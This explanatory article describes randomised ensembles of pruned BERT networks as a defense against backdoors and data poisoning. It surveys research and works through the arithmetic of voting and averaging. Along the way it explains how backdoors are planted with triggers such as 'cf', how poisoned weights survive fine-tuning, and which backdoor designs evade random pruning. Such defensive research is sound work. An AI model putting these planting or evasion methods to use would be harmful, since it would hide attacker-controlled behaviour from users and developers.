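# Randomised ensembles of pruned networks as a defense against data poisoning and backdoors

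## Backdoors, pruning and model ensembles

A randomised ensemble of pruned networks is a defense for machine learning models that may contain hidden malicious behaviour. The defender copies the suspect model several times, deletes a different random set of internal components from each copy, and combines the copies' outputs into one answer. The defender hopes that the hidden behaviour depends on components that many of the copies have lost, and that every copy keeps enough of the model's ordinary ability.

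*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) demonstrates the kind of backdoor this defense is meant to counter. The researchers built a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative, using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They tampered with it so that a few meaningless strings such as "cf" controlled its answer. The tampered model labelled 93.1% of ordinary reviews correctly, against 92.9% for an untampered one, so its accuracy on those reviews did not reveal the tampering. But it labelled every negative review positive when one of the strings appeared in it. For one review that complained of a lifeless film, inserting "cf" in the middle of the sentence raised the model's estimated probability that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%.

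### Terms and measures

The hidden behaviour in this example is a backdoor, and "cf" is its trigger, the input pattern that activates it. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. For a sentiment classifier, the attacker might insert "cf" into some negative reviews and label them positive. The model then learns to label reviews containing "cf" as positive while also learning to judge reviews in general.

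Data poisoning is an older and broader category than backdoor attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. That attack, like the early ones on spam filters, made the whole system worse, which developers can usually detect by monitoring standard performance measures. A backdoor is harder to notice because the attack requires two steps, one during training and another when the model is used, when somebody has to put the trigger into the input. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) uses this requirement to distinguish backdoors from attacks that work through the training data alone.

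A backdoored model behaves normally when its trigger is absent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch on web text of which at most 0.1% was poisoned. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model of the same size. Even thorough testing on ordinary inputs therefore gives little reason to trust a model.

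Triggers can be written in natural language. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists whole sentences ("I watched this 3D movie last weekend"), changes of punctuation, particular sentence structures and writing styles, such as a request rewritten in mock-Elizabethan English. A structural trigger might turn a plain statement about enjoying tennis into one that opens with a "when" clause. No single word in the result is suspicious, so a defender who searches the input for rare words will find nothing. Kurita and colleagues also got a perfect result using the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers.

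Three numbers recur in this field. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The label flip rate (LFR) is narrower and applies to classifiers whose attacker has picked a target class, such as "positive". *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) gives it as a formula:

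LFR = (inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class) ÷ (all inputs from outside the target class)

The tester inserts the trigger into negative reviews only and counts how many the classifier labels positive. The tester leaves out positive reviews because even a classifier without a backdoor would label about half of a balanced test set positive, with or without the trigger. A success rate over the whole set would count all of those as successful attacks.

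Even the LFR is above zero for a model with no backdoor, because every classifier makes mistakes. Kurita and colleagues measured 4.2% on such a model. This clean-model flip rate is the level that a perfect defense could be expected to reach. It can be much higher when the trigger is a rewritten sentence, since rewriting may blur the sentiment itself. Success rates from different papers may also not be directly comparable. Hu and colleagues, for example, count a prompt as a success for the attacker if the model misbehaves in at least one of 32 attempts. This is sensible for a system that many people use many times, but it gives higher figures than a single attempt would.

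### What the defender has, and what remains unknown

Defenders face two rather different situations.

In one setting, a developer trains on outside data, such as text from the web, and has to assume that some of it is malicious. The developer holds the complete training set and controls the training run, so they can filter the examples, change the training method, or train many models on different parts of the data. They do not know which examples are bad, how many there are, what the trigger looks like, or whether there has been an attack at all. The attacker does not control the training process and can influence only a small fraction of the data.

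*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attempt with 100 documents failed. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, so a larger training set does not dilute the threat as one might expect. However, the backdoor in these tests was a crude one that ruined the model's output when the trigger appeared.

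In the other situation, a user downloads a finished model and adapts it. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so most people fine-tune a pretrained one, which means training it briefly on a smaller dataset for their own task. Planting a backdoor in the published model is called weight poisoning. The user has the weights, a clean dataset and control over the fine-tuning, but not the data on which the backdoor was learned. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) also assumes that the user doesn't know the trigger and has no clean copy of the same model to compare against, which is realistic for most users.

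Studies of backdoors have mostly assumed that the attacker poisons no more than about 5% of the training data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this limit makes sense only for an outsider. Someone who builds the model is a much stronger attacker, because they can poison all of the data if they choose. A defense that copes with light poisoning may fail against them.

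The attacker's one disadvantage is that the user trains the model last. Kurita and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not know the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) or other fine-tuning settings. They tested an easier case, in which the attacker has the user's dataset (which may be public), and a harder one, in which the attacker has only a similar dataset, such as Yelp restaurant reviews instead of film reviews. Their method for making the backdoor survive fine-tuning reached an LFR of 99.8% or more on sentiment classification in both cases.

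Fine-tuning on clean data does not simply remove the backdoor, because training changes each part of a network in proportion to how much it contributed to errors on the training examples. A string like "cf" hardly ever occurs in clean reviews, so the numbers that represent it receive almost no correction. Kurita and colleagues strengthened this effect by giving the trigger the internal representation of words like "great" before they trained the backdoor, and by penalising weight changes that later fine-tuning would tend to undo. When they raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, however, the LFR fell from 100% to 65%, and clean accuracy dropped by about two points. Spam detection was also harder to attack than sentiment classification, with an LFR of roughly 60% at best among the attacks that left the filter usable.

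The problem persists in newer models. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) starts from weight-poisoned versions of BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA, all with an attack success rate above 95%. Hu and colleagues consider an attacker who only puts documents on the web, but anyone who later downloads a model trained on them still receives poisoned weights. In their tests, a model with 4 billion parameters went through three stages of further training on clean data. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the model still produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of the triggered prompts by the generous 32-attempt measure, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string.

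A defender's options depend on what they have access to, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defenses on that basis. Some clean the data before training, some change the training itself, and others use a small clean dataset to try to detect or suppress the backdoor in a finished model. Random pruning belongs to the last group.

### Attention heads, and what pruning removes

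BERT and nearly all later language models are transformers. A transformer turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the feed-forward part processes every word's vector separately, and the attention part moves information between words.

The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each word *i*, a head computes a set of attention weights *a*(*i*, *j*), one for every word *j* in the text, which are never negative and add up to 1. Its output for word *i* is the weighted sum

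output(*i*) = Σ*ⱼ* *a*(*i*, *j*) · *v*(*j*)

where *v*(*j*) is a vector that the head derives from word *j*. If *a*(*i*, *j*) is close to 1, word *j* dominates what this head passes on to word *i*; if it is close to 0, the head ignores word *j* there. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144.

Attention heads are a natural place to look for a backdoor. A BERT classifier typically bases its prediction on one special position at the start of the text, and information moves between positions only through attention. The trigger "cf" in the middle of a review can therefore change the prediction only if some heads carry its influence to that position. The backdoor may not be confined to a few heads, however, since many heads may carry the signal and the association between "cf" and "positive" may be stored elsewhere in the network.

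Pruning means removing weights, neurons or heads from a network, usually by setting them to zero. A pruned copy's mask is the list of components removed from it. A pruned head adds nothing to its layer's output, but the remaining heads still contribute. Pruning may reduce accuracy, and a defender with clean data can fine-tune the pruned network to recover some of it.

### Three ways to combine models

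An ensemble is a group of models, called members, whose predictions are combined. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote, in which each member votes for one class and the ensemble outputs the class with the most votes, regardless of the members' confidence.

The second rule, averaging of output probabilities, does take this into account. A classifier normally produces a probability for each class before it picks one. The ensemble takes the mean of these probabilities over its *K* members,

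*p*(class) = (1/*K*) · Σ*ₖ* *pₖ*(class)

and chooses the class with the highest mean.

Majority voting and averaging can give different answers, which matters for backdoors. Suppose three members classify a negative review that contains a trigger. One still has the backdoor and gives "positive" a probability of 1.00, while the others have lost it and give 0.30 and 0.40. The vote is two to one for "negative", which is correct, but the mean is 0.57, so averaging gives the attacker's answer, "positive". This is realistic, given that the triggers of Kurita and colleagues pushed the model's confidence to practically 100%. Averaging can also be right when voting is wrong. If two members give "positive" probabilities of 0.55 and 0.60 and the third gives 0.05, the vote is for "positive", but the mean is 0.40, so averaging correctly gives "negative".

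Weight averaging combines the members' parameters, one by one, into a single model, which leaves no separate outputs that could outvote a backdoor. The result takes little compute to run because there is only one network to query. However, the members need the same architecture and, in practice, usually a common ancestor, because otherwise parameters in the same position have different functions in different members. Chapagain and colleagues mention two earlier defenses, Fine-Mixing and Fine-Purifying, that merge a backdoored model with a clean one in a similar way. Averaging is less useful without a clean model. If the members are copies of one backdoored model with different parts set to zero and no further training, averaging only shrinks each weight in proportion to the number of copies that dropped it.

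### How ensembles and pruning came together

Ensembles were first used in this field to protect people who train on untrusted data. Leo Breiman introduced bagging in 1996 to make predictions more stable. It trains each model in the ensemble on a bootstrap replicate of the training set, a random sample of the same size drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% do not appear. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier, and that bagging was already known to reduce the influence of outliers. They tested it on a widely used spam filter and on a system for detecting intrusions through the web, and called the results preliminary but very promising.

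Plain bagging is weak because nearly every ensemble member sees some poison. With ten poisoned examples in a large training set, the chance that a replicate misses all ten is about 1 in 22,000, and on average a replicate contains the same share of poison as the full set. To lower that share, the defender has to draw suspicious examples less often, as Biggio and colleagues discuss, and so needs some idea of which examples are suspicious. Later researchers trained members on much smaller or separate parts of the data, which let them prove guarantees against poisoning.

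Engineers originally used pruning to reduce the computation needed to run networks, and found that they could remove many neurons with little loss of accuracy. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) adapted it as a defense for customers who outsource training to a company they do not trust. The customer runs the trained network on a clean validation set that the attacker has never seen and records each neuron's average activity. They then remove neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls below a preset limit. The method relies on the idea that backdoors tend to use neurons that are mostly inactive on ordinary inputs. Combined with fine-tuning, it weakened or removed the backdoors in three image and speech systems.

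This procedure follows a fixed rule and produces one network, and Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the rule can prepare for it. Choosing the components at random makes the choice harder to predict, but a single random choice may well miss the backdoor, which is a reason to prune many networks this way and combine their predictions. Bagging alone cannot help a user who has clean data but a poisoned downloaded model, because every member of the ensemble would start from the same poisoned weights and resampling the clean data would not remove the poison. The members must instead differ in which components are pruned. Chapagain and colleagues tried this on BERT in 2025, removing attention heads at random as one of six pruning strategies.

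## How a randomly pruned ensemble is built and how it votes

Chapagain and colleagues describe their randomised ensemble in a single sentence. They do not state how many heads they removed, how many models they built or how they combined the models' answers. A defender copying the method therefore has to choose most of the details.

The closest complete recipe comes from outside security research. In *Prune and Tune Ensembles*, Whitaker and Whitley (2022) wanted more accurate image classifiers without training many networks from scratch. They trained one parent network, cloned it, pruned each clone at random, trained each clone briefly and averaged the clones' outputs. The parent can be any network, including a pretrained one, so a defender can apply the same recipe to a downloaded model that may contain a backdoor.

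### The procedure

For a BERT classifier with 144 attention heads, the steps are:

1. Take the suspect model and a clean dataset for the task.
2. Draw a random mask, for example a list of 72 heads.
3. Copy the model and remove the heads on the mask from the copy.
4. Fine-tune the copy on the clean data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a new mask each time, until there are *n* members.
6. Run each new input through all *n* members and combine their answers.

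The cloning, random pruning, brief training and combining follow Whitaker and Whitley. Removing whole attention heads follows Chapagain and colleagues. The figure of 72 is illustrative.

Step 3 amounts to giving every head a switch. If *c*ₕ(*i*) is what head *h* contributes to the vector of word *i*, the attention part of a layer computes

attention(*i*) = Σₕ *ξ*ₕ · *c*ₕ(*i*)

where *ξ*ₕ is 0 if the head is on the mask and 1 otherwise. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used switches of this kind to find out how many heads BERT needs. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) uses the same definition of head pruning for a more recent language model, but makes each variant by switching off just one head. That changes the model very little, so it would probably be too mild for a defender who wants most members to lose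 a backdoor.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Chapagain and colleagues cite a different method, stochastic activation pruning (SAP), as the source of their random ensemble. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) designed SAP in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* to defend against adversarial examples. These are inputs that an attacker alters slightly, after training, so that an honestly trained network with no backdoor misclassifies them.

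SAP works on activations, the numbers that a layer's neurons produce for one particular input. It gives activation *h*ⱼ the sampling probability

*p*ⱼ = |*h*ⱼ| ÷ Σₖ |*h*ₖ|

and draws *r* times from the layer, with replacement. Any activation that never comes up becomes zero. An activation survives with probability 1 − (1 − *p*ⱼ)*ʳ*, and SAP divides each survivor by this probability, so that every activation keeps its original value on average. Suppose a layer has the activations 8, 1, 1 and 0, and *r* is 4. The 8 then survives 99.8% of the time and each 1 survives 34% of the time. A surviving 1 grows to about 2.9 to make up for the times it is missing.

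SAP randomly samples which activations to keep on every run, and Dhillon and colleagues averaged the outputs of several runs without fine-tuning the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.8% to 83.3% when SAP drew as many samples per layer as there were activations. They also tried dropout, which switches off neurons with equal probability regardless of the size of their activations, and found that it gave little protection. They could not explain why SAP seemed to work when other kinds of randomness did not.

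Later evaluations contradicted SAP's claimed robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) listed SAP among the defenses it had broken. In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) found an error in that test, but their corrected attack still reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

Neither the original result nor its reversal tells us much about backdoors. The methods also differ in almost every detail:

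| | Dhillon and colleagues (SAP) | Whitaker and Whitley | Chapagain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | resist altered inputs | accuracy at low cost | remove backdoors |
| What they remove | activations | connections or neurons | attention heads |
| How they choose | at random, favouring the smallest | at random, or in complementary pairs | at random |
| When they draw | afresh on every run | once per member | once per member |
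| Training after pruning | none | brief | not stated for the ensemble |
| Number of members | several runs | up to 128 | not stated |
| Combining rule | average | average of probabilities | not stated |

SAP is more likely to keep large activations, so a trigger that produces unusually strong activations would tend to survive it. Choosing heads with equal probability does not favour such a trigger.

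### How many heads to remove

The defender influences the survival rate, the probability that a pruned member still responds to the backdoor, mainly by choosing the removal rate. Removing more heads should make each member more likely to lose the backdoor, but at some point the member also loses its ordinary ability.

BERT tolerates a lot of random pruning if fine-tuning follows. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed random heads from BERT-base and then fine-tuned it for ten passes over the training data. They obtained the following accuracies on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, and QNLI, a question-answering task:

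| Heads removed | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| none | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| 30% | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| 50% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| 70% | 90.9% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 87.1% | 81.8% |

Each figure for a pruned model is averaged over three random masks, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Removing half the heads seems a reasonable starting point for sentiment classification, though a more difficult task may need a lower rate. These accuracies are for single pruned models, and combining several may recover some of the lost accuracy.

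Accuracy also depends on which layers lose their heads. When Budhraja and colleagues removed every head from the six middle layers, SST-2 accuracy fell to 87.8%, compared with 92.3% when they emptied the top three and bottom three layers. A random mask can also empty a layer. If each head has a 50% chance of removal, a given layer loses all its heads about once in 4,096 masks. If the chance is 90%, a given layer is emptied in 28% of masks, so a typical member would have three or four layers with no attention. The defender can prevent this by removing the same number of heads from every layer. Whitaker and Whitley found little difference between pruning layer by layer and pruning across the whole network, but they worked with image classifiers.

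Less of a network can be pruned if it isn't fine-tuned afterwards. Michel and colleagues removed attention heads from a trained BERT classifier without retraining it, starting with the least important, and could remove about 40% before accuracy dropped sharply. Random pruning can also remove important heads, so its limit without retraining is probably lower.

Larger models may not tolerate losing heads as well as BERT does. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a small test that disabled three random early-layer heads, one at a time, in a model with 7 billion parameters. In one setting, disabling either of two heads made almost no difference to accuracy on school mathematics problems, but disabling the third lowered it by 45 percentage points. The researchers call the test preliminary and draw no conclusion from it, partly because the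 model may have lost the ability to format its answers rather than the ability to reason. But if a model has even one head like this, a mask that removes a random half of the heads has an even chance of removing it.

### Fixed masks, fresh masks and overlap

The defender can draw the masks once and keep them, or draw new ones for every query. Step 4 requires fixed masks, because fine-tuning a new set of members for every query is impractical. With new masks, the defender keeps a single network and switches off different heads on each run, as SAP does with activations.

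Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, compared such schemes for a different purpose, to measure how far an image classifier's predictions can be trusted. MC-dropout is at one extreme. It draws a new mask on every run and so behaves like an unlimited number of very similar models. A small group of separately trained networks, which are much less alike, is at the other extreme. They attribute MC-dropout's weaker results partly to overlap between its masks, since two members that keep mostly the same components will mostly give the same answer. Their own method uses a fixed set of masks and controls how much they overlap.

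The overlap between random masks is easy to work out. If every member keeps a share *s* of the heads, two members have on average about

*s* ÷ (2 − *s*)

of their heads in common, counting all heads that at least one of them keeps. For *s* = 0.5 this is a third: each member keeps 72 heads, and 36 of those are the same. If the defender removes only 30% of the heads, the overlap rises to 54%.

Whitaker and Whitley reduce overlap by drawing masks in complementary pairs. The second member of a pair keeps exactly what the first one lost. For a backdoor this replaces some luck with certainty. Imagine that the backdoor works only if two particular heads are both present. At most one member of each pair can have both, so an ensemble made of such pairs can never give the backdoor more than half the votes. If either of the two heads is enough by itself, though, at least one member of every pair keeps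 the backdoor, and it can never get less than half. (An ensemble of pairs has an even number of members and needs a rule for ties.)

### Pruning before or after fine-tuning

The defender can fine-tune the suspect model once and prune copies of the result, or prune the copies first and fine-tune each of them. The first option takes far less compute. The second may help each member recover its accuracy, and it changes the remaining weights, which may weaken the backdoor further. Liu and colleagues found that pruning and fine-tuning together disabled backdoors more effectively than either did alone, though they pruned by activity rather than at random.

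Earlier work on attention heads also favours pruning before fine-tuning. Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tune the downloaded model once to score its heads, then remove the selected heads from the original download and fine-tune again. Chapagain and colleagues use the same order for their gradient-based method, which removes the heads with the least effect on errors. Random masks need no scores, so the defender can skip the first round of fine-tuning. A bad random mask is also unlikely to leave a BERT model untrainable. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, found that even the worst parts of BERT they could select remained highly trainable after structured pruning, which removes whole components.

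Both of these head-pruning defenses stop removing heads when accuracy on clean validation data falls below a limit. A random ensemble could similarly discard any member whose accuracy on that data is too low, but this would favour masks that kept the useful heads. Zhao and colleagues observed a head that attended strongly to the word "bad" in an ordinary review and to the trigger in a poisoned one. If many heads serve both purposes, the screening would raise the survival rate.

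### What it costs

Training compute grows with the number of members when each one needs its own fine-tuning. Chapagain and colleagues trained for three passes over 60,570 examples in batches of 32, or about 5,700 training steps. Eleven members would need about 62,000. This is feasible for BERT and takes far less compute than pretraining one model. For a large language model, though, it may cost more than a user who downloaded the model to save money is willing to pay.

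Every query also has to go through all the members, and removing heads reduces the added computation only a little. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) finds that BERT becomes steadily smaller and faster as more heads are removed, and that it makes little difference which layers they come from. The gains are modest because attention accounts for only about a third of BERT's parameters. When Michel and colleagues removed half the heads, the model ran 17.5% faster on large batches and 1.9% faster on single inputs. Eleven members with half their heads removed would therefore need between 9 and 11 times the computing time of the original model, and about 9 times the storage. These savings require deleting the heads, because multiplying their outputs by zero saves neither time nor storage.

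If the pruned networks are not fine-tuned separately, the defender stores only one network plus 144 on-or-off switches for each mask, which nearly eliminates the storage problem. Each query still takes *n* runs.

### The arithmetic of the vote

Take one triggered input, such as a negative review containing "cf". Let *q* be the survival rate on this input, so that a member with a random mask gives the attacker's answer with probability *q*. If the defender draws *n* masks independently, the probability that exactly *k* members give the attacker's answer is

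P(*k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *qᵏ* · (1 − *q*)*ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. This is the binomial distribution. With two classes and an odd number of members, the backdoor wins when more than half of them obey it, so the probability that it wins is the sum of P(*k*) over all *k* greater than *n*/2.

With three members, the backdoor needs two or three votes, and the sum is 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³. At *q* = 0.4 this gives 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352, slightly better for the defender than the 0.4 of a single pruned model. Larger ensembles move the result further:

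| Survival rate *q* | 1 member | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 | almost 1 |

Voting suppresses a backdoor when *q* is below one half and strengthens it when *q* is above one half, because the share of members in which the backdoor works tends to get closer to *q* as the ensemble grows. The share typically differs from *q* by about √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), which at *q* = 0.4 is 0.15 for 11 members and 0.05 for 101. In a large ensemble, the share is therefore almost always on the same side of one half as *q*. Condorcet's jury theorem describes the same effect in juries, where a majority verdict is more reliable than a single juror's only if the average juror is right more than half the time.

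The table also gives some idea of how many members to use. To keep the backdoor's chance of winning below 1%, the defender needs 13 members at *q* = 0.2 but more than 130 at *q* = 0.4. Close to one half, voting hardly helps at any realistic size. At *q* = 0.48, the backdoor still wins about a third of the time against 101 members. But the defender cannot measure *q* without the trigger, which the defender does not have, and so cannot read the right number off the table. Without knowing *q*, a defender who adds members for safety may instead make the backdoor more reliable.

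A low average survival rate doesn't guarantee that the defense works either, because the attack's success rate against the ensemble depends on how *q* varies between inputs. Suppose *q* is 0.2 for 70% of triggered reviews and 0.9 for the remaining 30%. The backdoor then works on a single pruned member 41% of the time on average. With 101 members, the attack still succeeds on about 30% of the reviews, those where *q* is 0.9. Putting the average of 0.41 into the formula would wrongly predict that the ensemble defeats the attack nearly every time.

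With more than two classes, the backdoor's target class can win with fewer than half the votes if the other votes are split between classes. This is another reason not to prune so heavily that members start making unrelated mistakes.

### What independent masks leave in common

The formula assumes that the masks are independent, which a defender can ensure by drawing them with a random number generator. But all members descend from the same poisoned model, and *q* depends on that model and the input. If the attacker has spread the backdoor over so many heads that 95% of random masks leave it working, then *q* is 0.95 however many masks the defender draws. This is how the similarity between members that Durasov and colleagues describe appears here: the votes are independent for a given model and input, but they can all be biased toward the same answer.

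Every member also inherits the word vectors, where Kurita and colleagues planted part of their backdoor, and the feed-forward part of each layer. The masks do not change these parts, though fine-tuning on clean data will alter them slightly. Experiments are needed to determine whether *q* tends to fall below one half in practice.

The 0.25 calculated for 11 members at *q* = 0.4 means different things for fixed and fresh masks. With fixed masks, it is the risk that the defender's single draw of masks leaves the backdoor working on that input. If the draw is unlucky, the same members will probably fail on many other triggered inputs. With fresh masks, 0.25 is the attacker's chance on each attempt, so an attacker who can submit the same text ten times has a 0.94 probability of succeeding at least once. Fresh masks therefore suit a system in which a single success does little harm. Fixed masks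 at least give a repeated query the same answer.

### Voting or averaging

Whitaker and Whitley average the ensemble members' probabilities because this is standard in image classification. Against a backdoor, averaging instead of voting can shift the threshold away from one half.

Suppose that a share *f* of the members obey the backdoor and give the attacker's class a probability of *c*, while the others give it a probability of *u*. Averaging produces the attacker's answer when *f* · *c* + (1 − *f*) · *u* is greater than one half, which means when

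*f* > (0.5 − *u*) ÷ (*c* − *u*)

Backdoored members are often extremely confident, so we can set *c* = 1. If the review is somewhat ambiguous and the other members give "positive" a probability of 0.3, the threshold falls from 50% of the members to 29%. In an ensemble of 11, four backdoored members are enough, because the mean is (4 × 1 + 7 × 0.3) ÷ 11 = 0.55. With voting, the backdoor would lose seven to four. At *q* = 0.4, the backdoor's chance of winning is 0.70 with averaging and 0.25 with voting. With 101 members, its chance rises to 0.99 with averaging and falls to 0.02 with voting.

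The difference is much smaller when the other members assign a high probability to the correct label. If they give "positive" a probability of only 0.05, the threshold is 47%, and the attack needs six of 11 members to respond to the trigger under either rule. Averaging is therefore most dangerous on ambiguous inputs, and a trigger that rewrites the whole sentence may make its sentiment ambiguous.

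If pruning has weakened the backdoor so that members that respond to the trigger give "positive" a probability of 0.6, while the others give it 0.1, the threshold rises to 80% of the members. In general, if *c* and *u* are these two probabilities, averaging helps the attacker when *c* + *u* is greater than 1 and the defender when it is less than 1.

A third rule averages the members' raw scores before converting them into probabilities. *Stochastic Subnetwork Annealing* (2024) uses it for an ensemble of randomly pruned image classifiers. For two classes, the raw score is in effect ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which has no upper limit, so one very confident member can outweigh several others. Suppose the backdoor makes one member out of five give "positive" a probability of 0.9999, a score of 9.2, while the other four give it 0.10, a score of −2.2 each. The mean score is slightly above zero, so the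 ensemble outputs "positive". Averaging the probabilities would give 0.28 and a plain vote would be four to one against, so either rule would output "negative". A defender who expects a backdoor to make members very confident should avoid averaging raw scores, and has some reason to prefer a plain vote.

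## What random pruning does to a backdoor inside one model

Whether voting weakens or strengthens a backdoor depends on the backdoor's survival rate. That rate depends on how many heads carry the backdoor and how many of them it can lose before it stops working. Two backdoors that use the same heads can have nearly opposite survival rates if one fails when any head is missing and the other works as long as one head remains.

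### An example with five heads

Suppose that five of the 144 attention heads in BERT-base carry a backdoor, and that the defender removes 43 heads at random from each member, or about 30%. Suppose also that the backdoor is fragile, meaning that it needs all five heads. It then survives only in members whose 101 remaining heads include all five. The probability of this is

101/144 × 100/143 × 99/142 × 98/141 × 97/140 = 0.165

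With a survival rate of 16.5%, the backdoor determines the result of an eleven-member vote only about 0.4% of the time, so the defense works well.

Now suppose that the backdoor is redundant, so that any one of the five heads is enough. A member loses this backdoor only if its mask happens to contain all five heads, which has a probability of

43/144 × 42/143 × 41/142 × 40/141 × 39/140 = 0.002

The backdoor survives in 99.8% of members, and voting does not help at all.

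A real backdoor may lie somewhere in between. The table also shows what happens if the defender removes half the heads instead of 30%:

| Heads the backdoor needs, out of five | Survival rate, 43 heads removed | Vote of 11 fooled | Survival rate, 72 heads removed | Vote of 11 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all five | 16.5% | 0.4% | 2.9% | almost never |
| any four | 53% | 58% | 18% | 0.7% |
| any three | 84% | 99.7% | 50% | 50% |
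| any two | 97% | almost always | 82% | 99.3% |
| any one | 99.8% | almost always | 97% | almost always |

If a backdoor still works after losing one of its five heads, removing 30% of the model's heads is no longer enough to defeat it. Removing half would be enough, but not if the backdoor still works after losing two or more.

More generally, if each member keeps a share *s* of the heads and *c* heads carry the backdoor, the survival rate is about *sᶜ* for a fragile backdoor and 1 − (1 − *s*)*ᶜ* for a redundant one. As *c* grows, pruning removes a fragile backdoor more often and a redundant one less often.

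Random pruning works poorly against a backdoor that sits in a single head. If the defender removes 43 heads, that head remains in 70% of members, and the backdoor determines the majority vote of eleven members about 92% of the time. If the backdoor needs two heads to work, it survives in 49% of members, just under half.

More severe pruning can defeat a redundant backdoor, but it also makes the model less accurate. With five redundant heads, the defender would have to remove 126 of the 144 heads (87.5%) to bring the backdoor's survival rate just below one half. That is close to the 90% at which BERT lost almost six points of accuracy on film-review sentences in tests by Budhraja and colleagues.

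This example is only illustrative, since heads may not divide neatly into those that carry a backdoor and those that don't, and removing one may weaken the backdoor without disabling it. The calculation also ignores the fine-tuning after pruning, which may weaken what remains of the backdoor. Most experiments relevant to whether real backdoors survive pruning were run for other purposes.

### Neurons that only the trigger activates

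Some of the clearest evidence that backdoors are concentrated in certain neurons comes from image and speech networks. Liu and colleagues studied a backdoored face-recognition network that identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses, the trigger, as one chosen person. They recorded the activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, which scans for patterns, with each neuron representing one pattern. Some neurons were almost inactive on ordinary faces but became active when the sunglasses appeared.

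When they pruned this layer in order of activity, least active first, the earliest removals made no difference, because neither ordinary nor triggered inputs activated those neurons. The next neurons responded only to the trigger, so removing them sharply reduced the attack success rate while accuracy held up. After that, they were removing neurons the network needed for ordinary inputs, and accuracy began to fall.

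Pruning until accuracy had fallen by about four points cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for spoken digit recognition, and from 98% to 35% for traffic sign recognition.

The sharp drop came only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. A random mask would not necessarily have to remove that many, because many of the neurons removed earlier had nothing to do with the backdoor. But the results do not show whether these backdoors were fragile or redundant. The procedure removed the dormant neurons one after another, so the effect of removing, for example, a random third of them and keeping the rest was not tested.

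### Heads drawn to the trigger

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, looked for something similar in attention heads. They trained many sentiment classifiers, some clean and some with a backdoor triggered by a character, a word or a short phrase. They looked for heads in which a large share of the words in a text give their highest attention weight to the same word or punctuation mark, such as "brilliant" or a comma in an ordinary review. When they inserted the trigger into the same review, many of these heads switched to the trigger, whatever the rest of the text said. They call this attention focus drifting.

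Drifting was much more common in backdoored models than in clean ones. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, 86% of the backdoored models had at least one head that normally focused on punctuation or another separator but switched to the trigger, compared with 1% of the clean models. For heads that normally focused on strongly positive or negative words, the figures were 79% and 10%.

However, many heads drifted. On IMDB, the average backdoored model had about 26 drifting heads out of 96, assuming no head was counted twice, and most were in the last three layers. The total of 96 comes from Lyu and colleagues' description of their BERT as having 12 layers of 8 heads, whereas BERT-base has 144 heads.

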